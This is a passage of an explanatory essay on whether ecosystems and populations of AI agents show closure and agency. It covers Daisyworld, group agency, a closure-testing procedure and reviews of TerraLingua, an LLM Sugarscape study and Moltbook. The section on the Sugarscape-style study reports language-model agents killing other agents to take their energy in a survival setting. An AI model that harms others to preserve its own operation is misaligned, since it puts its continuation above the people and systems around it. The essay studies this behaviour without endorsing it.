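A simple model helps test this defence. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) describes an imaginary planet called Daisyworld, where the only plants are black and white daisies. They differ mainly in albedo, the fraction of sunlight they reflect. In the main version of the model, albedo is 0.25 for black daisies, 0.75 for white daisies and 0.5 for bare ground. Black patches are therefore warmer than white ones.

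Both species grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing at about 5°C and 40°C. Their growth rate β at a local temperature T is:

β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

The area α that a species covers then changes at the rate:

dα/dt = α(xβ − γ)

Here x is the area of bare fertile ground and γ is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3. When the areas have stopped changing and both species survive, xβ must equal γ for each, so both have the same growth rate β. Since black patches are warmer, their temperature must be as far above 22.5°C as that of white patches is below it. In this version black patches are 10°C warmer than white ones, so they settle at 27.5°C and white patches at 17.5°C. These temperatures stay the same however bright the sun is, as long as both species survive.

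The planet's average temperature behaves more strangely. If A is the planet's average albedo, the temperature of the black patches is:

T(black) = T(planet) + 20 × (A − 0.25)

When the sun brightens, white daisies spread and the planet's albedo, A, rises. But T(black) stays at 27.5°C, so T(planet) has to fall. In Watson and Lovelock's equations, with their values, the two species can live together while the sun's brightness is between about 0.74 and 1.36 times its reference value. As the sun brightens over that range, a planet without life would warm from about 5°C to 51°C, while Daisyworld cools from about 26°C to 19°C.

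No part of Daisyworld measures the planet's temperature or compares it with a target. Watson and Lovelock point out that the daisies restore their local temperatures although "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system". The figure of 22.5°C is the temperature at which daisies grow fastest, and each daisy responds only to its local conditions.

To test whether the result depended on their choice of colours, Watson and Lovelock changed the model so that white clouds form over the black daisies, which makes those daisies cool the planet. The white daisies die out, but the black ones still steady the temperature. This works because daisies grow fastest at an intermediate temperature. Whichever way they push the temperature, it eventually reaches a point where more daisies would mean slower growth.

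Daisyworld may even be closed, at least partly. Watson and Lovelock don't discuss closure, but their equations can be used to compare how each species does with and without the other. When the sun is at about 0.94 of its reference brightness, each species covers about 34% of the planet. Without the white daisies, the black ones cover only about 28%, and without the black daisies, the white ones cover only about 25%. Black daisies are too warm and white ones are too cold, so each benefits from the other's effect on the planet's temperature, even though they compete for ground. Near the ends of the brightness range, only one species benefits. The help may also be too indirect for the strict definition of closure, because it comes through the planet's temperature.

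### Is Daisyworld regulated?

By the standard of Bich and colleagues, Daisyworld is dynamically stable but has no regulation. The daisies steady the temperature that their own growth depends on, and they respond only by covering more or less ground. No separate part of the system detects a change in sunlight and switches the daisies to another way of working.

Daisyworld also fails to show the asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require. The daisies' areas determine the planet's albedo, and so affect its interaction with sunlight, but those areas are ordinary variables in the model. No further equation describes the daisies changing the terms of the interaction. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes agents as systems in which norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. Daisyworld has an equilibrium, but the model gives no reason to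 say that it has a goal, so a response spread across a whole system need not be an action.

Lovelock developed the Daisyworld model to defend the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins had objected that organisms would need foresight or planning to do this. According to *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008), the model was meant to show that planetary self-regulation can arise automatically from physically realistic feedback.

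Gaia's defenders call a system regulated if it keeps a variable steady, whereas Bich and colleagues apply the word only to a particular mechanism. *Daisyworld and physiological rein control* supports the broader use. It compares Daisyworld with "rein control" in the body, in which two controls pull a variable in opposite directions, and concludes that both usefully model forms of biological regulation. Insulin, for instance, lowers blood sugar and glucagon raises it. The comparison works for how the two systems behave, but the pancreas contains cells that sense blood sugar and specialize in releasing these hormones, and Daisyworld has nothing similar.

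Lenton and Lovelock (2001) add evolution to the model. They report that random mutation and natural selection can widen the range over which the temperature stays steady and improve the response to disturbances over time. This makes the stability look less like a lucky choice of starting conditions. The planet still isn't an agent, since selection favours whichever daisies leave more descendants under the conditions they face.

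Daisyworld is a good answer to the objection that a planet would need foresight to keep its temperature steady. But it also weakens any argument that a steady environment shows planetary agency, because a temperature that can stay steady without foresight is poor evidence that anything is pursuing a goal.

Some later work on Gaia relies less on feedback. *Beyond planetary-scale feedback self-regulation* (2021) asks whether the Earth produces itself in the sense of autopoiesis, and reports self-producing organizations in a simple network of the planet's chemical reactions. *Closure of Constraints in the Earth System* uses the concept of closure that philosophers have applied to ecosystems, and acknowledges that it is still hard to say where an ecosystem ends and which of its parts have functions. Even if the Earth turned out to be closed in this sense, it would need to meet further conditions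 to be an agent.

### Could a forest have a little agency?

The argument so far treats agency as something a system either has or lacks. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that norms can be stronger or weaker, so perhaps a forest or savanna that shapes its own fire regime has a small degree of agency.

Savanna grasses that sustain the fires they depend on also change the effect of lightning strikes. After a fire, little is left to burn, so another strike has little effect until the grass grows back. The savanna therefore affects the conditions of its interaction with lightning, more at some times than others, in a way that helps maintain the grasses. This resembles the diver's change in p more closely than a forest's drought response does, because the fire regime results from the vegetation as a whole.

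But the savanna's response is very limited. Fuel builds up whether or not another fire would help. If a change in climate made fires too frequent for the grasses to recover, the shortage of fuel would make fires less frequent, but this is the same kind of feedback that steadies Daisyworld. If this feedback counts as a little agency, so does the feedback in the chain of enzymes whose product inhibits its own production, and the scale no longer separates agents from systems that are merely stable.

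A more useful scale would measure how many different responses a system has and how well it matches them to threats to itself as a whole. *E. coli* would score above zero because it can change its direction and its diet. A savanna would score close to zero, though it might score higher if its dormant seeds turned out to respond differently to different disturbances.

### Closure and anticipation

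López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose a theory of agency that starts from closure. They use diagrams of how a cell fabricates and assembles its own parts, and add the different time scales on which these parts act, decay and regrow. By removing relations from the full diagram, they get simpler kinds of organization, which help them to separate four conditions:

- Autonomy: the system regenerates its own constraints while exchanging matter with its surroundings.
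- Goal-directedness: the system tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive.
- Agency: the system changes its interaction with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures, using its own internal organization.
- Open-endedness: the system can rebuild the variables, measurements and norms that define its future survival.

In López-Díaz and Gershenson's closure-based theory, a system can be autonomous and goal-directed without being an agent. Agency also requires anticipation, which earlier accounts did not explicitly require. López-Díaz and Gershenson also say that views based on self-stabilization, including that of Barandiaran and colleagues, are too permissive, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable behaviour. This is partly unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 conditions exclude a thermostat because its norm comes from its user.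 But the criticism does apply to the literal reading of their definition, on which a forest acts when its trees close their pores.

The clock in *Synechococcus* illustrates anticipation, because it lets the cell track day and night and time its activities accordingly. Many trees also prepare for winter by dropping their leaves as the days shorten, before the hardest frosts. But each tree does this separately, so this is evidence of anticipation by trees, not by the forest. In the savanna, the amount of fuel reflects past growth and fires, and nothing adjusts it to likely future fires.

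López-Díaz and Gershenson also claim that closure produces a primitive form of anticipation when its processes unfold over different time scales. Closure always involves several time scales, but their argument probably doesn't make every closed forest an agent, because the closure they have in mind includes what they call semantic closure, in which symbols such as genes help to build the machinery that interprets them. A forest contains many genomes, but none of them is a description of the forest that its parts use to rebuild it. They offer a provisional list of signs researchers could use to test for agency, so whether any ecosystem anticipates is partly an empirical question.

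### Agents that are not closed

Closure may be neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that has beliefs or similar states about how things are, goals or similar states about how things should be, and the capacity to act on those beliefs in pursuit of those goals. They argue that courts, companies and other organized groups can meet this standard.

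The group's beliefs can't always be a simple tally of its members' beliefs. Suppose a committee will replace a machine if, and only if, the machine is dangerous and a new one is affordable. Its three members disagree:

| | Is it dangerous? | Is a new one affordable? | Replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

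Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for replacing the machine, and a majority votes against replacing it. The committee needs a procedure to avoid contradicting itself. It could vote only on the two reasons and draw the conclusion that follows. It would then decide to replace the machine, although most members oppose this. List and Pettit see this as a reason to treat the group as an agent with attitudes of its own.

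The committee can meet this account's standard for agency without being closed, because it doesn't have to maintain its members or equipment. The members get their food elsewhere, a supplier repairs the computers, and the committee's founders may have fixed its goals. A closed forest, by contrast, maintains itself but has no apparent beliefs, goals or procedure for reaching decisions.

Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that goals set by founders are not the committee's own, so the committee fails the condition of normativity. They could also argue that some groups are closed after all, because their account allows a self-sustaining network to consist of social habits as well as chemical reactions. For example, staff might learn their jobs through a company's routines and then keep those routines going. But this defence makes closure much easier to achieve, since the routines need not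 maintain the people or the computers.

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk compares the three conditions with accounts of agency based on intention, and argues that only an approach like that of Barandiaran and colleagues can establish autonomous agency in systems that contain humans but are not themselves human. Part of the disagreement with List and Pettit may come from the word "autonomous". A court can weigh evidence and act on its conclusions even if a legislature created it and defined its purpose, just as an employee can act on instructions she didn't write. The objection about borrowed goals is also much weaker if a group can change its own charter, because it then has some control over the goals it acts on.

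## How would one test a population of AI agents for closure?

The definition of closure mentions constraints and dependences but not cells or species, so its wording does not exclude a group of AI agents. The theory's defenders disagree about whether anything outside biology could meet it in practice. Mossio and Bich thought this "highly unlikely", whereas López-Díaz and Gershenson say closure doesn't depend on what a system is made of. Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues (2016) went beyond biology in *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems*, suggesting that closure can apply, "at least in principle", to social-ecological systems such as farms, fisheries and cities, where people interact closely with other living things.

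### An orchard and its growers

Nunes-Neto and colleagues use the example of apple production in Chapada Diamantina, a region of Bahia in Brazil where a farming area adjoins a national park. Apple trees provide flowers for wild bees, which pollinate the trees. The trees then bear fruit, and soil organisms break down fruit and other dead matter, releasing nutrients that the trees take up. The researchers treat the trees, the bees and the soil organisms as a closed set of constraints on the flow of carbon. The link from bees to soil organisms is the weakest, because it runs through the fruit and soil organisms can also live on fallen leaves.

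Nunes-Neto and colleagues then add two levels of social norms. Growers' practices act directly on the orchard, for example through expectations about how much fruit the trees should produce. Laws, values and the lending policies of public banks act on the growers. They list norms at these levels instead of people because one person can work at both, as a farmer does who plants trees and also argues about farm law.

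The apple trees cannot reproduce without the growers, so the living part of the orchard is not autonomous. An orchard is therefore a closer comparison for AI agents than a wild forest, since agents rely on an operator for their models and computing power. But the 2016 paper doesn't extend closure to software. It sets aside purely social systems, such as a communication network on the internet, because their natural components are arguably negligible.

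### From the definition to a procedure

Montévil and Mossio propose closure as an "operational tool" for marking the boundaries between interacting systems. El-Hani and colleagues turn this into a rule that something is inside a system only if it both depends on the system's constraints and enables them. López-Díaz and Gershenson add a workflow for checking such claims by experiment. Combining these gives a procedure that an analyst could use on a population of AI agents:

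1. Choose what to explain and the period to study, which must be long enough for the slowest repairs to happen.
2. List the constraints, including everything the operator supplies.
3. Draw an arrow from X to Y wherever X helps to produce, repair or replace Y.
4. Remove every constraint that has no arrow coming in or no arrow going out, along with its arrows.
5. Repeat step 4 until every remaining constraint has both.
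6. Test the arrows by intervening, and try the analysis again with other reasonable lists and periods.

Step 4 needs repeating because removing one constraint can leave another with nothing to depend on or nothing to enable. The order of removal doesn't affect the result. If every member of a group depends on and enables other members of that group, none of them can be removed first, so none is ever removed. The procedure therefore always ends with the largest such group, or with nothing if no such group exists.

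The remaining constraints could still form two separate loops, or two loops linked in only one direction, like the wood, log jam and marsh. The analyst should therefore also check that a path of arrows leads from each constraint to every other.

Agents are hard to place on the list. Many AI agents start up, do a job and stop. Such a run is a process, channelled by the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the operator's instructions and any files the agent reads. An agent that keeps a memory between jobs could appear on the list through its memory file. So if the procedure finds closure, the closed set may consist mostly of files.

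### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a few hundred agents that track shipping delays and write reports for customers. This example is invented, and its links are simpler than those of any real system would be. The agents share four things:

- Notes, which contain what the agents have learned about ports and carriers, and a record of each script that failed and who fixed it.
- A library of scripts. Some find damaged entries in the notes and rebuild them from the agents' messages, and others compile the customer reports.
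- A test suite that shows which scripts have stopped working.
- A reputation table that scores agents on how well their past fixes have held up. The agents use it to decide whose fix to accept.

The notes, scripts, tests and scores all need upkeep. Agents that edit the notes at the same time overwrite each other's entries. Scripts fail when the outside services they use change. Old tests miss new kinds of failure and old scores become misleading, so the agents use the record of failures in the notes to add tests and update the scores. Six months is long enough for all these repairs to happen many times.

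The list also includes the model weights, the data centre that stores the files and runs the agents, the operator's instructions, and the customer reports. A report is a constraint because it guides a customer's decisions and reading it doesn't change it.

| Constraint | What on the list helps to maintain it, apart from what the operator supplies | What it helps to maintain | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
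| Notes | Script library | Tests, reputation table | Stays |
| Script library | Tests, reputation table | Notes, customer reports | Stays |
| Test suite | Notes | Script library | Stays |
| Reputation table | Notes | Script library | Stays |
| Model weights | Nothing | All the files | Goes |
| Data centre | Nothing | All the files | Goes |
| Operator's instructions | Nothing | All the files | Goes |
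| Customer reports | Script library | Nothing | Goes |

The first round removes the weights, the data centre and the instructions, because nothing on the list maintains them. It also removes the customer reports, because they maintain nothing on the list. A second round removes nothing more. The notes, library, tests and table all have paths to one another, so they form one closed set. The other four constraints connect this set to the systems around it, so its corrected openness ratio is 4/4, or 1.

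The closed set contains four kinds of shared file but not the model. Every repair relies heavily on the model's weights, but they are outside the set because the agents don't produce or repair them. If the agents used their notes to train the model's next version, they would be helping to produce the weights, which would then join the set.

The result also depends on what the list includes. Suppose customers pay for the reports and the operator spends the money on the data centre. If an analyst added these payments, they could trace a path from the reports back to the data centre, and the closed set would then include much of the company. That might reasonably describe a business, or growers who live by selling apples, but it would no longer be a claim about the agents alone. Requiring direct dependence would exclude this path, because a sale and a purchase come between a report and the upkeep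 of a server.

### Testing the arrows

An arrow in the diagram is only a hypothesis. To test the arrow from the library to the notes, an experimenter has to damage the notes and see whether the library affects their repair. Removing the library alone would reveal little at first, because the notes would still be intact.

The comparison is easier in software than in a forest because an experimenter can start two copies of the population from the same saved state. Suppose she damages 100 entries in each copy, blocks access to the library in one of them, and finds that the agents restore 90 entries with the library and 30 without it. The library would then account for 60 of the repairs. She would need many runs, because agents that start from the same state may behave differently. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a paper on the design of groups of AI agents, describes role-specific memory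 with its own access rights. Such controls would let the experimenter block a single file without deleting anything.

López-Díaz and Gershenson warn about "fat-handed" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intends. If blocking the library also made agents waste hours retrying the same command, every kind of repair would slow down. The experimenter could check for this by blocking an equally busy file that has no part in repairing the notes.

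She also has to allow for substitutes. The tests and the reputation table both help the agents repair scripts, so blocking either one might have little effect while the other is available. To find out how much they contribute, she has to block each separately and then both together. If the table made no difference even with the tests blocked, she would remove its arrow to the library, and the table would drop out of the closed set. The notes, tests and library would still form a loop. The arrow from the library to the notes has no such alternative, so there would be no loop without it.

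If the whole set is closed, damage should also spread around the loop. If the agents lose the scripts that repair the notes, the notes should deteriorate first. The record of failures then becomes unreliable, so the tests and scores get worse, and eventually the agents have trouble repairing the remaining scripts. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise think that a claim of closure is stronger if disturbing an indispensable constraint also impairs the regeneration of others.

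### When the operator makes a backup

Now suppose the operator adds a backup system that saves each entry in the notes as an agent writes it and restores anything missing or garbled every night. The agents still run their repair scripts each morning, but there is nothing left for them to fix. The backup does all the repair of the notes, so an arrow from the backup to the notes replaces the one from the library, and nothing on the list maintains the backup.

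| Round | Constraints removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data centre, instructions, backup | Nothing on the list maintains them |
| 1 | Customer reports | They maintain nothing on the list |
| 2 | Notes | Only constraints removed in round 1 maintained them |
| 2 | Script library | It now helped to maintain only the customer reports |
| 3 | Test suite, reputation table | The notes that maintained them and the library they helped to maintain have both gone |

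Nothing remains, so this population has no closed set, although three of the four shared files still depend on other shared files. The notes help maintain the tests and the table, which help maintain the library, but none of these files helps maintain the notes any longer.

An observer might not notice any difference between the two versions. The agents run the same scripts, write the same tests and send customers the same reports. An activity log could show a repair script starting and finishing every morning in both versions, even though in one of them the script no longer repairs anything.

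Blocking the repair scripts would distinguish the two. The damage then spreads from the notes to the other files unless there is a backup, which keeps the notes in good condition. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a claim of closure is weaker if a supposedly internal constraint is dispensable, or if the experimenter or a host supplies it. Here, the library is dispensable for repairing the notes, and the operator supplies the replacement.

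If the experimenter switched off only the backup, the scripts would start finding damage again and might keep the notes in order. If they did, the population would have become closed only when the backup stopped. Before that, it had a spare way to maintain its notes but wasn't using it. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that the backup had never contributed anything.

The example also shows a weakness in the procedure, because a tiny change in the scripts' share of the repairs can reverse the result. An enabling constraint only has to help, so if the scripts made one repair in every hundred and the backup made the other 99, the arrow from the library would remain and all four files would pass as a closed set. If the scripts made none, all four would fail and there would be no closed set.

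A graded result would be more informative. López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend scoring each candidate constraint from 0 to 1 on how strong the evidence is that it matters, that the system regenerates it, and that nobody outside keeps supplying it. They would report all the scores without combining them into one number. An analyst could also report the share of each file's repairs that the agents make using the other shared files. In the example, the share for the notes would fall gradually towards zero as the backup took over.

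### Is the test too easy?

Two agents might pass the test if each has a memory file and uses it to repair the other's. Each file then depends on the other and enables it, so the pair is closed. Few people would compare this pair to an ecosystem such as a forest. If closure is this easy to achieve, finding it in a large population may not tell us much.

Fewer pairs pass than it seems, because the contents of each agent's file have to affect how it repairs the other's file. If an agent could make the repair just as well with an empty memory, using only the model and the operator's instructions, its file doesn't enable the repair. An agent that restores its partner's file from a duplicate probably needs little more than a copy command. To pass, each agent's file would have to contain something that helps with the repair, such as a record of which of the other's entries are usually wrong.

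Some pairs will still pass, and the theory doesn't rule out small closed sets. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) illustrates closure with only three constraints, which channel released energy into work that rebuilds all three. It attributes closure to sets of molecules that catalyse one another's formation, but not to cars, which don't build the parts that channel their energy. By this standard, two memory files that really maintain each other are more like the molecules than like a car.

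The objection is much stronger against treating a pass on the test, by itself, as evidence about a whole population. As with a forest, an analyst also has to report how much of the upkeep the closed set covers, and two files among ten thousand would cover very little.

### Do files need maintaining?

Another objection is that stored files hardly decay. A cell has to replace its enzymes as they break down, but a file can remain unchanged for years if nobody edits it. If the agents' files would last the whole period without maintenance, there are no arrows between them.

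Physical storage decays, but the data centre's staff replace failed disks and its software corrects errors in the stored data. That leaves two ways for files to deteriorate. Agents can damage them through careless edits, as they do with the notes in the example, or the world can change so that an accurate file becomes wrong.

Careless edits are a closer parallel to decay in an organism than outdated information is, because the system's own activity causes the damage. It is less clear that going out of date is a form of decay, since a list of port closing times can become wrong without any change to its text. One could reply that a constraint matters only through the properties that let it guide a process, and that the list has lost the relevant property, its accuracy. This seems reasonable, but it makes the need for maintenance depend on events outside the system. If ports never changed their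 hours, the list would need no upkeep, whereas an animal's tissues would wear out even in constant surroundings.

An experimenter can measure how much maintenance a file needs by stopping all repairs in one copy of the population while the agents carry on with their other work. If half the usable entries go bad every h days, the share still usable after t days is:

(1/2)^(t/h)

With h at 30 days, less than 2% of the entries would still be usable after six months, so if the file stays accurate, something must be maintaining it. With h at ten years, about 97% would be usable, and the file could go the whole six months without maintenance. The objection therefore holds only for some files. It also gives a reason to be suspicious of agents that constantly rewrite a file that would have stayed accurate without them.

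### Processes without constraints

An analyst could avoid deciding what counts as a constraint by comparing processes alone. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) describes an earlier idea of this kind, Di Paolo and Thompson's operational closure, in which the processes of a system enable one another. Brown and Vittadello (2025), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, give the approach a mathematical form. Their graphs have processes as points, and an arrow from p to q means that two things are true:

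- q would not be happening in this system if p had not happened.
- p and q overlap in space during some interval and physically interact there.

A graph is closed if every process has an arrow coming in and an arrow going out. It is strictly closed if no smaller part of it is closed, and Brown and Vittadello prove that a strictly closed graph is always a single cycle. If the upkeep of each file in the invented example counts as a process and each arrow still holds, the graph contains two such cycles. One runs from the notes through the tests and the library back to the notes, and the other goes through the reputation table instead of the tests. Strict closure therefore doesn't identify all four files as one system.

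Because Brown and Vittadello treat constraints as processes too, an analyst doesn't have to decide at each time scale whether a structure is a constraint or a process. Their approach also lets the analyst compare a detailed description of a system with a coarser one and check whether the cycles match.

The main drawback is that many more systems count as closed. Brown and Vittadello say that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle all have closed processes, though not necessarily closed constraints. Two agents that keep answering each other's messages would also count, because each would stop if the other did, even though neither builds or repairs anything the other uses. This makes the test much less useful for finding out whether a population maintains itself.

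The process graph is stricter in other respects. It draws an arrow from p to q only if p is necessary for q, while a constraint only has to help. If the agents can repair a script using either the tests or the reputation table, neither is necessary, and both arrows disappear. The requirement of physical contact also excludes many links between agents. In Brown and Vittadello's example, a tree drops a seed that grows only after later rain, so the tree enables the new plant only indirectly. Similarly, an agent may write a note and shut down hours before another agent reads it. To connect the two agents, the analyst would have to add the note's storage as another process.

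Durable files also complicate the test. In Brown and Vittadello's chemical example, one reaction makes a molecule that another needs. The second reaction depends on the first continuing if the molecule breaks down quickly, but if the molecule is stable and the system has a large stock of it, the first can stop without affecting the second. Likewise, when there is a store of files that stay accurate, the agents that produce them can stop without affecting the agents that use them.

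The same chemical example has no cycle when the three reactions appear separately, but grouping the first and third creates one. Grouping can also make the population with the backup look closed. If an analyst combines the notes and the script library into a single item called "shared files", the diagram has an arrow from the shared files to the tests, because the notes help maintain the tests, and an arrow back, because the tests help maintain the library. The set now looks closed, although only the operator's backup repairs the notes.

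Brown and Vittadello's method for comparing descriptions can detect this mistake. It checks whether every cycle in the coarse diagram corresponds to a cycle in the detailed one. Combining the notes with the library fails this check because the detailed diagram has no cycle. The check also works on a diagram of constraints, so an analyst can use it and still distinguish constraints from processes.

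## Do the AI agent populations observed so far maintain themselves in this way?

Researchers have studied populations of AI agents in simulated worlds, on a public website, and on a message board that agents set up inside an AI company's computers. None of these studies tested for closure, for example by damaging one shared file and checking whether the upkeep of other files suffered. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent projects with groups of language-model agents and reports no such test. It mentions self-maintenance only as something agents might achieve through their own words, "if it occurs".

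The published results help answer four simpler questions about each population: what outlasts the individual agents, who repairs it, what fails when it is gone, and what comes from outside the population. The answers can support three claims. Agents coordinate if they adjust their actions to one another. They have a lasting culture if later agents use or build on what earlier ones left. The population is closed only if the things its agents maintain also help maintain one another in a circle.

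### A world where agents leave notes

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world of the same name, a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around. Each agent runs on a language model, which receives a description of what is nearby and chooses one action per time step. Agents gain energy from food and lose some at every step. They die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. An agent can use energy to produce an offspring, which inherits the parent's personality settings with random changes. Every run began with 20 agents and ended after 3,000 steps, or earlier if the population died out.

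Agents can also write "artifacts", short texts that stay in the world as long as their author chooses, including forever. Other agents can read, edit, carry off or destroy them. Since no agent lives longer than 100 steps, these texts are the main way for information to last.

The researchers compared eight versions of this world, with five runs of each. In the baseline version, food was scarce and agents saw only the present step, plus their last action and a brief note they had written to themselves. The other versions each changed something, such as how much history agents saw or whether they could read artifacts. Average results for six of the versions were:

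| Version | Steps the population lasted | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot read artifacts | 2,250.6 | 3.29 |
| Baseline | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| No motivation in the instructions | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755.2 | 2.84 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 418.6 | 3.70 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 107.8 | 9.62 |

The remaining two versions removed the agents' personalities and deducted energy from them for each artifact. In the creative version, agents wrote a great deal but neglected to eat and reproduce, so the average population lasted barely longer than one full lifespan, compared with more than 16 lifespans for the average baseline population.

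Later agents used what earlier ones had left. One agent placed markers along a path, and others followed them to find their way and gather food. A "collaboration wiki" listed five agents who had contributed to it or to related texts. Late in one run, some artifacts contained orders for everyone to report to a command hub, and others were manifestos for independence written in response. On average, about 41% of the agents in a community read its artifacts, compared with 6% of outsiders. In the baseline version, the longest chain of artifacts that each built on an earlier one averaged 175 links. The researchers used language models to infer these chains from the records and acknowledge that such models can misclassify events, so the exact figure is uncertain.

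Building on a text is different from maintaining it. An artifact with an unlimited lifespan stays legible without upkeep, though a list of food locations soon goes out of date. Agents did update such lists, but the study measured the artifacts' ancestry, novelty and complexity, not whether agents repaired damaged or outdated ones.

The chains of descent can't establish closure, however long they are, because a newer text is never the ancestor of an older one, so the chains never form a loop. Closure would need artifacts that help maintain each other. For example, a food map might help agents keep a contributor guide up to date, while the guide helps them keep the map accurate.

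The version with unreadable artifacts, which agents could write but not use afterwards, comes closest to a removal test. Collective memory and division of labour fell to their lowest levels, and the agents split into more communities, yet the populations lasted about 35% longer than in the baseline. The artifacts supported the culture, but the populations evidently didn't need them to survive, which counts against a circle in which agents maintain artifacts and artifacts keep the population alive.

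The comparison isn't decisive, because hiding the artifacts also gave each agent less to read. The researchers suspect that this is why the agents survived longer. The artifacts might have helped agents find food but hurt them more by distracting them. The intervention was "fat-handed" in López-Díaz and Gershenson's sense, since it changed two things at once. A better comparison would replace the artifacts with irrelevant text of the same length. Five runs per version is also a small sample for outcomes that varied this much.

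In TerraLingua, the simulator supplies the food, the language model and the rules of inheritance. The agents eat the food but do nothing to produce it, and their artifacts cannot alter the physical world. The population renews itself through its offspring but, like a flame, depends on supplies it does not produce. TerraLingua is therefore good evidence of coordination and lasting culture, but not of closure.

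### Agents that forage, share and attack

TerraLingua at least made it possible for shared texts to maintain one another. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied a simpler world without lasting texts. They based it on Sugarscape, a well-known 1990s model in which agents with fixed rules compete for food. Their agents ran on language models instead and occupied a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150, while each food source provided 50. Agents could message others nearby, share energy with them, or kill them and take their energy. Each agent kept notes from only its last three steps.

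Nobody instructed the agents to survive, although their instructions explained that they would die if they ran out of energy. The researchers observed several kinds of behaviour:

- Foraging: single agents travelled longer distances than random movement would produce, and GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps.
- Reproduction: with plenty of food, and with sharing and attacking switched off, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially over 200 steps, with few deaths.
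- Attacking and sharing: when two agents had 20 units each and no food, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3%.
- Avoiding danger: when agents had to cross lethal poison to reach a treasure, the share of trials in which GPT-4o carried out the task fell from 100% to 33.3%. GPT-4.1 and two other models still did so every time.

The attack results are fragile. Adding a sentence that told GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game cut its attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%. All the attack rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each comes from only six trials.

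A robust drive to survive in every agent wouldn't make the population closed. An agent that avoids poison keeps itself running for longer, but it need not maintain anything else. Similarly, rabbits run from foxes whether or not their meadow is closed. An agent that kills its neighbour for energy may survive longer, but it removes part of the population instead of maintaining it.

Sharing is a better candidate. If one agent keeps another alive by giving it energy, and the second later does the same for the first, each has helped to maintain the other. To establish this, the researchers would have to trace these exchanges and show that the recipients would otherwise have died. They measured how often agents shared, but did not trace reciprocal exchanges. The shared energy would still come from the simulator, though that alone wouldn't rule out closure.

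Very little in this world outlasts an individual except its descendants, so there is very little to repair. In one test, where the simulator allowed reproduction only when there were fewer than 60 agents, groups of agents sometimes moved in the same direction. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that these were distinct groups or "cultures". The movement is evidence of some coordination, but the agents could have been responding alike to the same surroundings without inheriting anything from earlier agents. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of a lasting culture and none of closure.

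### Who keeps Moltbook going?

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened on January 27, 2026. It works much like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities. It has far more agents than either simulation, but it is much harder to tell what they do by themselves.

When Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 that had posted or commented. It also cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 people controlled the registered accounts, an average of 88 each. One person could therefore be controlling what looks like a crowd of agents.

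Most of the data doesn't show how independent the agents are. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 175,036 agents over 61 days, but its data doesn't show which agents act independently and which ones people direct or operate by hand, because the site doesn't check. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or roughly one every three and a half minutes, day and night. This rate suggests that the posting was automated, but a person may still have chosen the topics.

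According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people usually do make such decisions. They write the configuration files that determine what an agent believes, how it writes and which topics it discusses. Some operators leave their agents a lot of freedom and others very little, but in either case these files come largely from outside the population.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate independent activity from human activity by its timing. The share it classes as autonomous was 9.2% at the peak before the site shut down, and 47.9% in the burst after it restarted. About three-quarters of the agents originally classed as autonomous then disappeared from the longer observation period. The study also traces a widely noticed story about AI consciousness emerging on the site to agents that showed clear signs of human involvement. A theme that spreads through a population of agents may therefore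 have started outside it.

The shutdown was an accidental removal test. When the site reset the agents' access, some could not return until their operators noticed the outage and logged them in again. A population could be closed and still depend on such access as an external condition, but at least some of these agents couldn't restore a connection that all their activity on the site relied on.

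The agents' conversations were also short-lived. Threads started by people attracted more engagement at first but faded faster, with a half-life of 0.58 levels of replies, against 0.72 for threads started by autonomous agents. If the decline is exponential, the share left after one more level of replies is:

(1/2)^(1/0.58) ≈ 0.30 for threads started by people

(1/2)^(1/0.72) ≈ 0.38 for threads started by autonomous agents

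Each level of replies gets only about a third as much engagement as the one before. When one autonomous agent commented on another's post, the second agent almost never commented in return. The rate of reciprocal comments was 23 times lower than in human social networks.

Low reciprocity doesn't rule out closure, because a circle of dependence can run through many members. But it does suggest that the many comments on Moltbook don't form a dense web of mutual support. The overall shape of the network isn't good evidence of closure either. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that agents in the first three and a half days were on average about three links apart, much as people are on human networks, but such patterns can arise in many kinds of network.

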